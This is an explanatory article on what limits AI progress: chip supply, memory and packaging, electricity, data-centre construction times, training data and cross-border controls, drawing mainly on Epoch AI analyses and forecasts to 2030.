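# Bottlenecks on AI progress: computing power, energy, skilled staff, and the movement of models and data across borders

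## How AI depends on chips, power, people and data

Companies that make chatbots, coding assistants and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems need fast-growing quantities of specialised processors, electricity, skilled staff and data. A bottleneck on AI progress is a shortage of one of these inputs, or a legal barrier to obtaining it, that slows the development or use of AI. Most people who study the matter agree that the inputs are scarce, but they disagree about which one will run short first, for how long, and how much that will slow the technology.

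Most of the debate is about compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run and experiment with AI models. Compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes around 1e26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If everyone on Earth did one such operation every second, the work would take about 400 million years.

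### From the factory to the finished model

An AI chip is a processor built to do the very large number of simple calculations that AI needs at the same time. Analysts usually compare these chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", after the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but do not manufacture them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, nearly all of these designs go to one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon.

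A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so chipmakers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) directly beside it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of this memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version, CoWoS, mounts both on a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows.

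The finished chips go into data centres, which are buildings full of computers with the equipment to power and cool them. Nvidia's standard rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the site that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is using at Abilene in Texas costs about $32 billion for construction and computing equipment, takes around two years to build and had some 3,000 workers on site in July 2025.

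The location of such a site depends largely on electricity. Operators connect to the public grid, build their own generators (usually gas turbines), or do both, as at Abilene, where gas came first and a grid connection was to follow. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run at full load, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Distance from customers matters much less, because a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model may take ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer.

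Once chips and power are in place, building a model takes people and data. Researchers and engineers design the model, run experiments to test their ideas, and then train it on text, images, video or other material. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Chips, weights and data can all cross borders, and governments regulate their movement. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

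### Three uses of compute

Training makes a model, and inference runs the finished model for users, as when a chatbot answers a question. Experiments are a third use of computing power, and a far larger one than most people tend to suppose. They include small-scale trial runs, tests of new methods, and models that the company never releases.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Only about $0.5 billion, or 7% of the total, went to the final training runs of the models it released. The estimate is based on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with the last quarter projected, and on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over time.

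Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, then checked whether OpenAI was a special case. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had published their compute spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of training the models each had released. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, against 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

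This division explains why a shortage can slow one use of compute and spare another. A company short of chips can protect its next big training run by cutting experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two even if a company's total compute grew more slowly, because the company could give training a larger share. This would slow the search for better methods, and the effect would show up later. A final training run can also shrink while total compute grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while its total spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The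 size of that one run was therefore a poor guide to OpenAI's supply of chips.

Inference competes with training for the same chips, and by 2025 it took about half of OpenAI's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But it puts different demands on them. Its speed depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on raw arithmetic, so FLOP counts can be misleading. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported, in *Our latest work*, that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for compute capacity. Inference is also easier to spread across many sites, since users hardly notice the distance, whereas developers prefer to train a model in one place, where the network has fewer points of failure. A region without a spare gigawatt may therefore still have room for plenty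 of inference. IFP, an American think tank, suggests that US policymakers could reserve scarce new power for training and leave inference to data centres abroad.

### Binding constraints

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the pace, so that more of any other input would not help. The cleanest case is one in which inputs combine in fixed proportions. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the amounts available of each input, and a₁, a₂ and so on the amounts that one working chip requires. The number of working chips is then

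Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

which is to say that output equals whatever the scarcest input allows. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. The table below applies it to an imaginary country. Each figure is the number of chips, in thousands, that the country's supply of one input could support.

| | Processors | Memory | Packaging | Power | Working chips |
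|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| Power doubles | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Memory rises by half | 1,000 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Packaging rises by a third | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

In this example, power is the first limit, but doubling it produces only a third more working chips because memory then runs out. Adding 50% more memory raises output by an eighth, and adding a third more packaging capacity raises it by a ninth. Each time, output grows proportionally less than the added supply because another input runs short. Something similar happened in the real industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how packaging limited output in late 2024 and early 2025, and how memory became the limit after TSMC expanded its packaging capacity.

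A Stanford course page applies the same rule to growth rates. With its default figures, chip production grows 45% a year, memory bandwidth 28%, energy 15% and network links 35%, so usable compute grows 15%. Raising energy growth to 50% lifts compute growth only to 28%, the rate for memory bandwidth. The page describes the calculator as a toy, partly because it treats the inputs as independent, although more chips require more energy. It also ignores unused stock, and the slowest-growing input limits growth only if all of it is in use. In the first row of the table, the country has processors for 400,000 chips that it cannot power, so processors could grow more slowly than everything else for some time without any effect.

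AI development does not need these inputs in fixed proportions. Better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Whether a shortage of one input limits progress depends on how well others can replace it, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) bases its analysis of researchers and compute on this point.

### Hard limits, delays and higher prices

Some constraints are hard limits, meaning that neither money nor waiting will remove them within the period that matters. These are rarer than they seem. Ostrovsky notes that training a frontier model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade. The largest power plant in the United States can generate only around 7 GW, but companies could link several data centres by fibre-optic cable. The stock of human writing is more likely to be a hard limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the indexed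 web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow by only half by 2030, though images, video and audio might triple the material available. An export ban may also be a hard limit for the companies it covers, at least for chips bought openly.

Delays depend on lead time, the time between ordering something and being able to use it. Epoch AI uses the term more broadly, for the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it, but acknowledges that the start and end points are hard to define. A large data centre typically takes one to two years to build, though xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Chips also sit unused between sale and installation. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million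 were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

When demand for computing power grows quickly, a modest delay has large effects. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company whose projects all run six months late has, at any given time, half the computing power it would have had on schedule.

Sometimes a shortage raises costs rather than setting a hard limit or causing a delay. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, but those who could pay still got chips. Ostrovsky thinks electricity shortages are mostly of this kind, because energy costs little compared with hardware and an operator who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. The same shortage can affect developers differently. A long queue for grid connections delays those who wait in it and raises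 costs for those who buy gas turbines instead.

### What one gigawatt can do

Many claims about AI's future are about gigawatts, so it helps to work through one conversion from power to training compute, stating every assumption.

MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a bank's chart, lists the H100 at 700 watts. The chip is only part of the load. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment such as network switches, and by 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses, which comes to 2.44, or roughly 2.5. Those factors describe a newer Nvidia system. For the H100's own servers, Epoch AI uses a single factor of 1.82 for everything except cooling and losses, and with the same 1.4 on top the total is 2.55, so the rounded figure holds. Each H100 then needs 1,750 watts:

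1,000,000,000 W ÷ 1,750 W ≈ 570,000 chips

An H100 can do about 1e15 FLOP a second at its peak. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 30% of peak is a reasonable assumption for a large training run. One hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so:

570,000 × 1e15 × 0.3 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.5e27 FLOP

Training compute of 1.5e27 floating-point operations is about three times what Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Frontier training compute has been growing around fivefold a year, and on that trend it would have reached this level about eight months after Grok 4.

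The 30% is the least certain number. Denain and Wu assume between 15% and 35% for ordinary training, which would put the result between 0.7e27 and 1.7e27 FLOP. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by trial and error. The hundred-day run length could also vary. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year and that runs beyond roughly nine months stop making economic sense. Nine months on the same chips would give about 4e27 FLOP.

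Newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 900,000 per gigawatt, compared with the 570,000 above. Most of those chips were from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. Epoch AI puts data centres' average draw at 60 to 80% of capacity, but the operator of a one-gigawatt site must still secure the full gigawatt for the peaks.

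The run uses about 1.4 billion chip-hours and costs between $2 billion and $4 billion at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. OpenAI's entire research and development compute in 2024 cost about $5 billion, and final training runs took about a tenth of that. If that share held, a developer that used a gigawatt for its final run would need several more gigawatts for the experiments leading up to it, unless it trained less often or experimented less.

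### Four views of the limits

There are four broad views on how far these limits will slow AI. The first is that long construction times will slow it, because each tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the wait before a company can use it. The second is that growth in compute can continue to 2030 because there will be enough of the inputs. Epoch AI projects that chip supply, if it were the only limit, would allow a training run of about 9e29 FLOP (with a range from 1e29 to 5e30), 600 times the gigawatt example. The third is that government and company decisions on export licences, building permits and investment budgets set the pace, and that physical shortages matter mainly because of how people respond to them. The fourth is that AI can do the work of scarce researchers and improve AI algorithms, which would speed up progress without additional hardware. Forethought's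 *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defends this possibility.

Epoch AI's researchers have published the main arguments both that construction times will slow the growth of training runs and that enormous runs will be possible by 2030. These views are closer than they sound, because a company might complete an enormous run by 2030 but later than the trend of the early 2020s implied. They differ on how much builders can shorten lead times when money is available, and on whether electricity, chips or memory will run short first. Those who emphasize decisions by companies and governments ask who can buy or rent compute, who can afford it, and whether controls on chips, models and data slow the targeted countries or merely redirect trade. The hope that automated researchers will speed up progress depends on whether human skill is really the scarce input,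 and on how much additional ideas would help without more chips to test them.

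## The view that long construction times will slow AI

Epoch AI argued in its September 2025 essay on lead times that construction will slow AI even if money and customers don't run out. A company has to wait longer for each tenfold increase in compute than for the one before, and it is unlikely to order the next until it has seen what the last one earned. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, the essay's estimate is around 2035.

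### Why larger clusters take longer

Larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain because developers have to get them in different ways. A developer that needs a few hundred chips can rent them from a cloud provider, sometimes with only six hours' notice. One that needs tens of thousands usually buys them and waits for delivery, as Meta did when it took six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster. Still larger amounts require building a data center, then a power plant, and eventually a chip factory. Epoch AI estimates the waits as follows:

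| What the company needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

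A factory upgrade takes two years mainly because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines. The estimate for a new factory adds time for permits and planning to the roughly three years that construction takes at TSMC's Arizona site. A $300 billion cluster could need tens of millions of chips, but TSMC made only one to two million H100s in 2024.

These figures give the essay's rough rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Going from $3 billion to $30 billion adds between six months and a year, while going from $30 billion to $300 billion adds two years or more. Much of the average increase therefore comes from the new factory, which no AI company has yet needed to pay for. The essay's estimates are also inconsistent. Its headline figure is a year per tenfold increase, but its discussion of uncertainty gives eight months as the main estimate and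 four months as plausible.

### How the delays add up

Longer waits would matter less if investors paid for everything at once. Epoch AI thinks they will not, because nobody knows how much a much larger model would earn. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold increase would cost $10 trillion or more, and an investor who had overestimated the returns would lose most of it. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for one tenfold increase, wait for the resulting model to reach customers, and look at its revenue before deciding on the next. Longer construction times would make them wait longer for that evidence.

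A simple calculation shows how longer lead times could delay the trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to about 2035. At 2.2 times a year, $15 billion grows to $1 trillion in 5.3 years, which from mid-2025 means late 2030. That is about a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps. If each tenfold step adds a year to the lead time, the final project takes 1.8 years longer than today's, which alone moves the date only to late 2032. But if each 2.2-fold increase has to wait for the one before it to finish, each takes about four months longer than the last, so the first five take 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 months. The trillion-dollar cluster then arrives in late 2034, close to the essay's date. If a tenfold increase adds only four months to the lead time, the same step-by-step calculation gives early 2032.

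More than half of the delay comes from the assumption that companies build one stage at a time. If they start the next site before the last one has paid off, long lead times postpone the whole schedule once but don't change the growth rate. Epoch AI acknowledges that better benchmarks might show investors what a model is worth before it reaches customers, that companies could apply for permits before they have funding, and that a government could pay for a crash programme. Even so, it expects lead times to stay long enough to cause a slowdown.

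### Ord's forecast

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown at about the same time for a different reason. His concern is how little each increase in compute achieves, whatever the construction schedule. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, he said that halving a language model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. As a formula, if E is the error and C the compute,

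E ∝ C^(−0.05)

because a million to the power of −0.05 is one half. A tenfold increase in compute therefore removes only about 11% of the remaining error. Ord grants that the relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, but he considers it a bad bargain.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord wrote that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Part of his reasoning was that developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning with relatively little extra compute, because it used far less than pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 10. Multiplying reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 110 to 200. Multiplying it by ten again raises the total to 1,100. Ord thought there was room for about one tenfold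 increase before the two stages were equal, and for another after that because OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a run about ten times larger. He also put the slowdown later partly because he expected a batch of new compute to arrive in 2026.

Ord suggests that scaling might matter about half as much as it did, though he does not predict that progress will stop. He also warns that the slowdown might not show up in tests, because companies can raise scores by spending more on inference and because reinforcement learning mostly improves skills that developers can check automatically. One reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, argues that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year, and better hardware by another 1.4. Together they increase effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stays at a fixed share of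 GDP. On Ord's formula, though, each tenfold increase removes only about a tenth of the remaining error. If he is right, investors will see less improvement for their money at each stage and have more reason to wait before funding the next.

### What companies built in 2025 and 2026

Spending has so far grown faster than the essay assumed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. At the essay's rate of 2.2 times a year, it would have spent around $35 billion. Higher rental prices for chips explain part of the difference, but other forecasters also expected OpenAI's data centre capacity to grow from 1.9 GW to 5 or 6 GW during 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about fourfold growth in computing power. According to the summaries in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending is growing three times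 a year at OpenAI and four times a year at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

This does not refute the argument about lead times. In the calculation above, the delayed path and the original trend are identical until mid-2026 and separate clearly only in 2027. Most of the capacity that opened in 2026 came from projects begun before the essay appeared. But the starting rate of 2.2 was too low, and returns have been less uncertain than the essay supposed. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

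Individual sites offer a more direct test of construction times. In March 2025 the largest AI data centre was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which needed about 300 megawatts (MW). That month xAI bought the site for a successor, Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment alone, in early November 2026. By the end of November, Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW, about four times the original Colossus. The capacity of the largest site therefore doubled roughly every ten months, the same rate Epoch AI finds since mid-2024.

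In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running at 1 GW and would reach 1.5 GW by April, as Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026) reported. Satellite images suggested that the cooling equipment then on site could support only about 350 MW, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*. With cooling included, the site probably passed 1 GW between April and early November, 13 to 20 months after xAI bought the land. That is longer than xAI's target of 12 months but shorter than the two to three years in the essay's table.

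It is harder to establish how much of the equipment was running. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, notes that some of the capacity SpaceX claims may consist of chips without power. The site was connected to the public grid only around the start of December 2026, and gas turbines supplied much of its electricity until then.

Other companies were slower. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when five American campuses would reach 1 GW of total power, including cooling. The table compares those forecasts with each site's IT power a year later, multiplied by 1.2 to 1.4 to allow for cooling and other overheads.

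| Campus | Main user | Forecast date for 1 GW | Estimated total power, end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | January 2026 | 1.2–1.5 GW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI | February 2026 | 1.5–1.7 GW |
| Fayetteville, Georgia | Microsoft, OpenAI | March 2026 | 0.8–0.9 GW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | May 2026 | 0.8–0.9 GW |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | July 2026 | 1.0–1.2 GW |

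Fayetteville and Prometheus had probably not reached 1 GW by late November, at least six months after they were forecast to. Prometheus had about the same computing power then as at the end of May, although Epoch AI had expected it to grow by about a third by October. About one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates are wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so either site might have passed 1 GW. The expected completion of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has also slipped, from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

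Projects can also change hands or fail. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI withdrew from a planned expansion at Abilene, and that the town of Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has another site, banned further data centres. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects half of all proposed sites above 100 MW to go ahead, and half of those to reach their planned power. It therefore concludes that operators will use about 25% of the planned power, which seems a little low because it leaves out sites that open at less than full size.

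These campuses went up quickly compared with the timelines in the essay's table. Epoch AI found that the largest sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, and several took less than two. The comparison somewhat overstates their speed, because the essay counts from the first plans to the finished model, while satellite images show only when work on the land begins. Companies have also overlapped their projects more than the essay assumed. Meta was building its Hyperion campus in Louisiana while xAI was still expanding Colossus 2. The essay projected that Hyperion would pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but the November 2026 projection is 2028.

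Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects the size of the largest site to return to its earlier trend around the end of that year, when a campus at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and then Hyperion should open. If both open on time, builders will have kept up the pace at a scale of at least 3.5 million H100-equivalents, over twice that of Colossus 2. A delay of a year would be the clearest evidence so far for the essay's view.

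### Moving compute from other uses

Simple arithmetic supports Epoch AI's estimate that developers can keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of compute. Final runs start from only about a tenth of research compute. The essay's 2.2-fold annual growth is in dollars, and chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so total compute grows roughly 2.9-fold. If training runs grow fivefold a year, their share rises from 10% to about 17% after one year, 30% after two and just over half after three. Over those three years, experiments would still get more compute each year. In the fourth year the final run would take about nine-tenths of the total and experiments would have to shrink sharply, so the slowdown would come late and rather suddenly.

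A company can also rent data centres that other companies have already built. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus, with around 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. Renting avoids construction time, but only while there is capacity left to rent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and their use grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold, they would use about 80% within five years. The world's supply is already growing more slowly than the leading developers' use. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

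Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach the nine-month limit around 2027, but possibly as early as 2025 or as late as 2029. After that, a larger run needs more chips working at once, and a developer that cannot rent them has to wait for a new data centre.

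## The view that growth in compute can continue to 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), Epoch AI asked how large a training run the world could support by 2030 if a developer were willing to pay for it. It concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible, a more optimistic view than in its essay on lead times a year later. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5e25 FLOP, and six more years of roughly fourfold annual growth would bring them to 2e29. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, which was itself about 10,000 times that of GPT-2, OpenAI's rudimentary 2019 model. Epoch AI mostly left aside whether anyone would spend around $200 billion on the chips.

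Epoch AI reached this answer by estimating four ceilings, each the largest training run that one possible limit would allow by 2030. It is 80% confident that the true value of each ceiling lies within the range given.

| Possible limit | What one developer could use | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
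| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays in signals between chips | runs of up to nine months | 3e30 to 1e32 |

These ceilings describe what industry could plausibly supply within six years. Physical limits are much higher. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that the energy available on Earth could support about 100,000 times as much chip production.

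### Power and chips

Epoch AI based its power estimate on the capacity of all American data centres, about 40 GW in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring it to about 90 GW by 2030. Non-AI uses such as internet services would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of that 30 GW and could put 80% of its share into one training run, or about 8 GW. With the chips it expected by 2030, 8 GW would be enough for roughly 2e29 FLOP in six months.

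The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so it changes a lot when either of them does. If total capacity grew 20% a year, about 59 GW would be left for AI. At 10% a year, it would be 11 GW. This is one reason for the wide range in the table.

Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow by between 30% and 100% a year, in line with the planned growth of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. It added up the chips that would be made by 2030, assumed that one developer would get between 10% and 40% of them, and set aside a fifth of that share for inference. The median result is 100 million H100-equivalents. An H100 does 2e15 FLOP a second if the developer stores numbers in 8 bits rather than 16, so 100 million of them running at 40% of peak for a little over four months would do 9e29 FLOP. A 2e29 FLOP training run needs only about 16 million chips for six months. The median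 estimate is well above what that run needs, but the bottom of the range barely covers it. If TSMC used all its most advanced production for AI chips, the ceiling would be about ten times higher.

### The supply of training data

Developers train language models on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest training sets that Epoch AI knew of in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, a small part of the 500 trillion on the indexed web. The summary of the analysis gives the 500 trillion figure in words, but the calculation treats it as tokens. The supply of text could be as small as 100 trillion tokens, counting only existing collections, or as large as 3,000 trillion with private data.

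To convert tokens into compute, Epoch AI used the Chinchilla rule, a finding from 2022 that a language model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens for each parameter, or weight. Training takes about six FLOP per token per parameter. With D tokens, N parameters and D = 20N, the compute is

C = 6 × D × N = 0.3 × D²

so the possible compute grows with the square of the data. The 500 trillion tokens on the web would support a run of 7.5e28 FLOP. A 2e29 run needs about 820 trillion. If the web grows by half by 2030, as Epoch AI expects, text alone would support about 1.7e29, which is only slightly short.

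Images and video could make up the difference. The internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI counted each image or second as 22 tokens, or about 440 trillion in total. Adding these to today's text gives a ceiling of about 2.7e29 FLOP. Epoch AI writes that images and video would allow runs ten times larger than text alone would, but by the formula above that would take more than twice as much visual data as it counted. The number of tokens per image or second of video is very uncertain, with estimates from 2 to 290 per image, and a model may not learn much about reasoning from video. Audio adds only 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

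The data ceiling has by far the widest range because squaring magnifies the uncertainty. A fiftyfold range in usable tokens becomes a range of more than three thousandfold in compute. Developers can raise the ceiling by training a model on less data than the rule recommends, though less efficiently. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Epoch AI thinks such models could exhaust the data at a tenth of the compute or less. Copyright claims could also remove some of the best text, such as books and news, even without rules on moving data between countries.

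The ceiling leaves out synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves. Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a developer can have a model write many programs, test them, and keep those that pass. Epoch AI estimated the compute required from earlier work in which letting a model reason step by step took ten times the inference compute and improved its answers as much as ten times the training compute would have. A developer could therefore have today's model reason step by step to write the training data for a model ten times larger. Generating the data would take about as much compute as the training, so total compute would double. When Epoch AI made this estimate, nobody had shown that the method works at scale for pre-training, and a model trained heavily on machine-made text may stagnate or get worse.

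Reinforcement learning changes the need for data more than any new source of text does. Because the model attempts each problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, a small set of problems can produce a great deal of training material. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used tens of millions of human-written tokens to train its R1 model to reason, and the model generated trillions more during that training. Hard problems with answers that a computer can check, such as programming tasks with tests, become scarce. Compute becomes scarcer too, because generating the attempts, simulating the environment and judging the results all use chips.

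Epoch AI thought in 2025 that developers might use up public text before 2027 without having to stop scaling. Reinforcement learning may not replace text everywhere, because it can only reinforce outputs a model already has some chance of producing, and many valuable skills can't be tested automatically.

### Delays between chips

A developer trains a model in batches, updating its weights after each one. Every batch has to pass through all the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and at each layer the chips exchange results. Adding chips does not remove this delay. Larger batches help up to a point, but beyond a certain size they teach the model little more. If t is the delay per layer, L the number of layers, D the number of tokens and B the batch size, the shortest possible run lasts

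T = t × L × D/B

To estimate how far delays within a cluster limit the size of a training run, Epoch AI assumed a batch of 60 million tokens, outsiders' guess for GPT-4, and a delay of 120 microseconds per layer. A model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers and need about 0.11 seconds per batch. Training it under the Chinchilla rule would take about 230 million batches, or a little over nine months, and use 6e31 FLOP. In a very large cluster, signals also have to travel between servers, which raises the delay to about 400 microseconds and lowers the ceiling to 7e30 FLOP. If batches grow with the model, the ceiling is between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP, at least 15 times what the 2e29 run needs.

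Training across several sites is slower because signals take time to travel between them. A signal takes about 110 milliseconds to travel twice around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop connecting the main American data centre regions. Even with that delay, a 300-day run could reach about 6e31 FLOP. The capacity of the links is a tighter limit, which Epoch AI expected to allow runs of between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP.

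### From 135 gigawatts to six

As in the Leontief formula, the smallest of the four ceilings sets the limit. Together they allow training runs of up to about 2e29 FLOP, with power the most likely to limit growth first and chips second. If the power supply were at the bottom of its range, the largest run would be 2e28 FLOP, a delay of about 20 months on a trend of fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI also thought power might be easier to expand than chip production, because more companies can build power plants than advanced chip factories.

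The 2e29 figure depends heavily on better hardware and longer runs. One gigawatt of H100s running for 100 days does about 1.5e27 FLOP, so a 2e29 run on the same chips would take about 135 GW, more than a quarter of the average output of all American power plants in 2023. Epoch AI's own starting point was Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s needing 27 MW of capacity. A run 5,000 times larger would also need 135 GW, although the match is partly luck, since Meta's chips ran closer to their peak but for only 72 days. Epoch AI then counted on three improvements:

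| Change | Power needed for 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100s for 100 days | 135 GW |
| Chips four times as energy-efficient | 34 GW |
| 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit | 17 GW |
| Runs three times as long | about 6 GW |

Chips seem to be on course for a fourfold gain in computing power per gigawatt over the H100. OpenAI's fleet had already reached about 1.6 times the H100's level at the end of 2025. Efficiency has improved by a factor of about 1.28 a year, and four more years at that rate would complete the gain.

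It is less certain that training runs will keep getting longer. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that training times might level off, and cited reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months, though its later data show runs still getting longer. If runs stayed at 100 days, one using 2e29 FLOP would need 17 GW of power, about twice what the 2024 analysis expected the company with the largest supply to have.

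### *AI in 2030*

The 2025 report extended the argument from training runs to investment, revenue, energy and the abilities of the resulting models. Epoch AI assumed by default that existing trends would continue, then looked for anything that would clearly stop them. Training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the largest run of 2024 fairly well. If the trend continued, the largest models of 2030 would be trained with about 1e29 FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the largest of 2025, in runs drawing about 10 GW. Developers' revenues had been growing about threefold a year, and at that rate would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Companies had already planned the clusters needed for compute to keep growing up to 2028.

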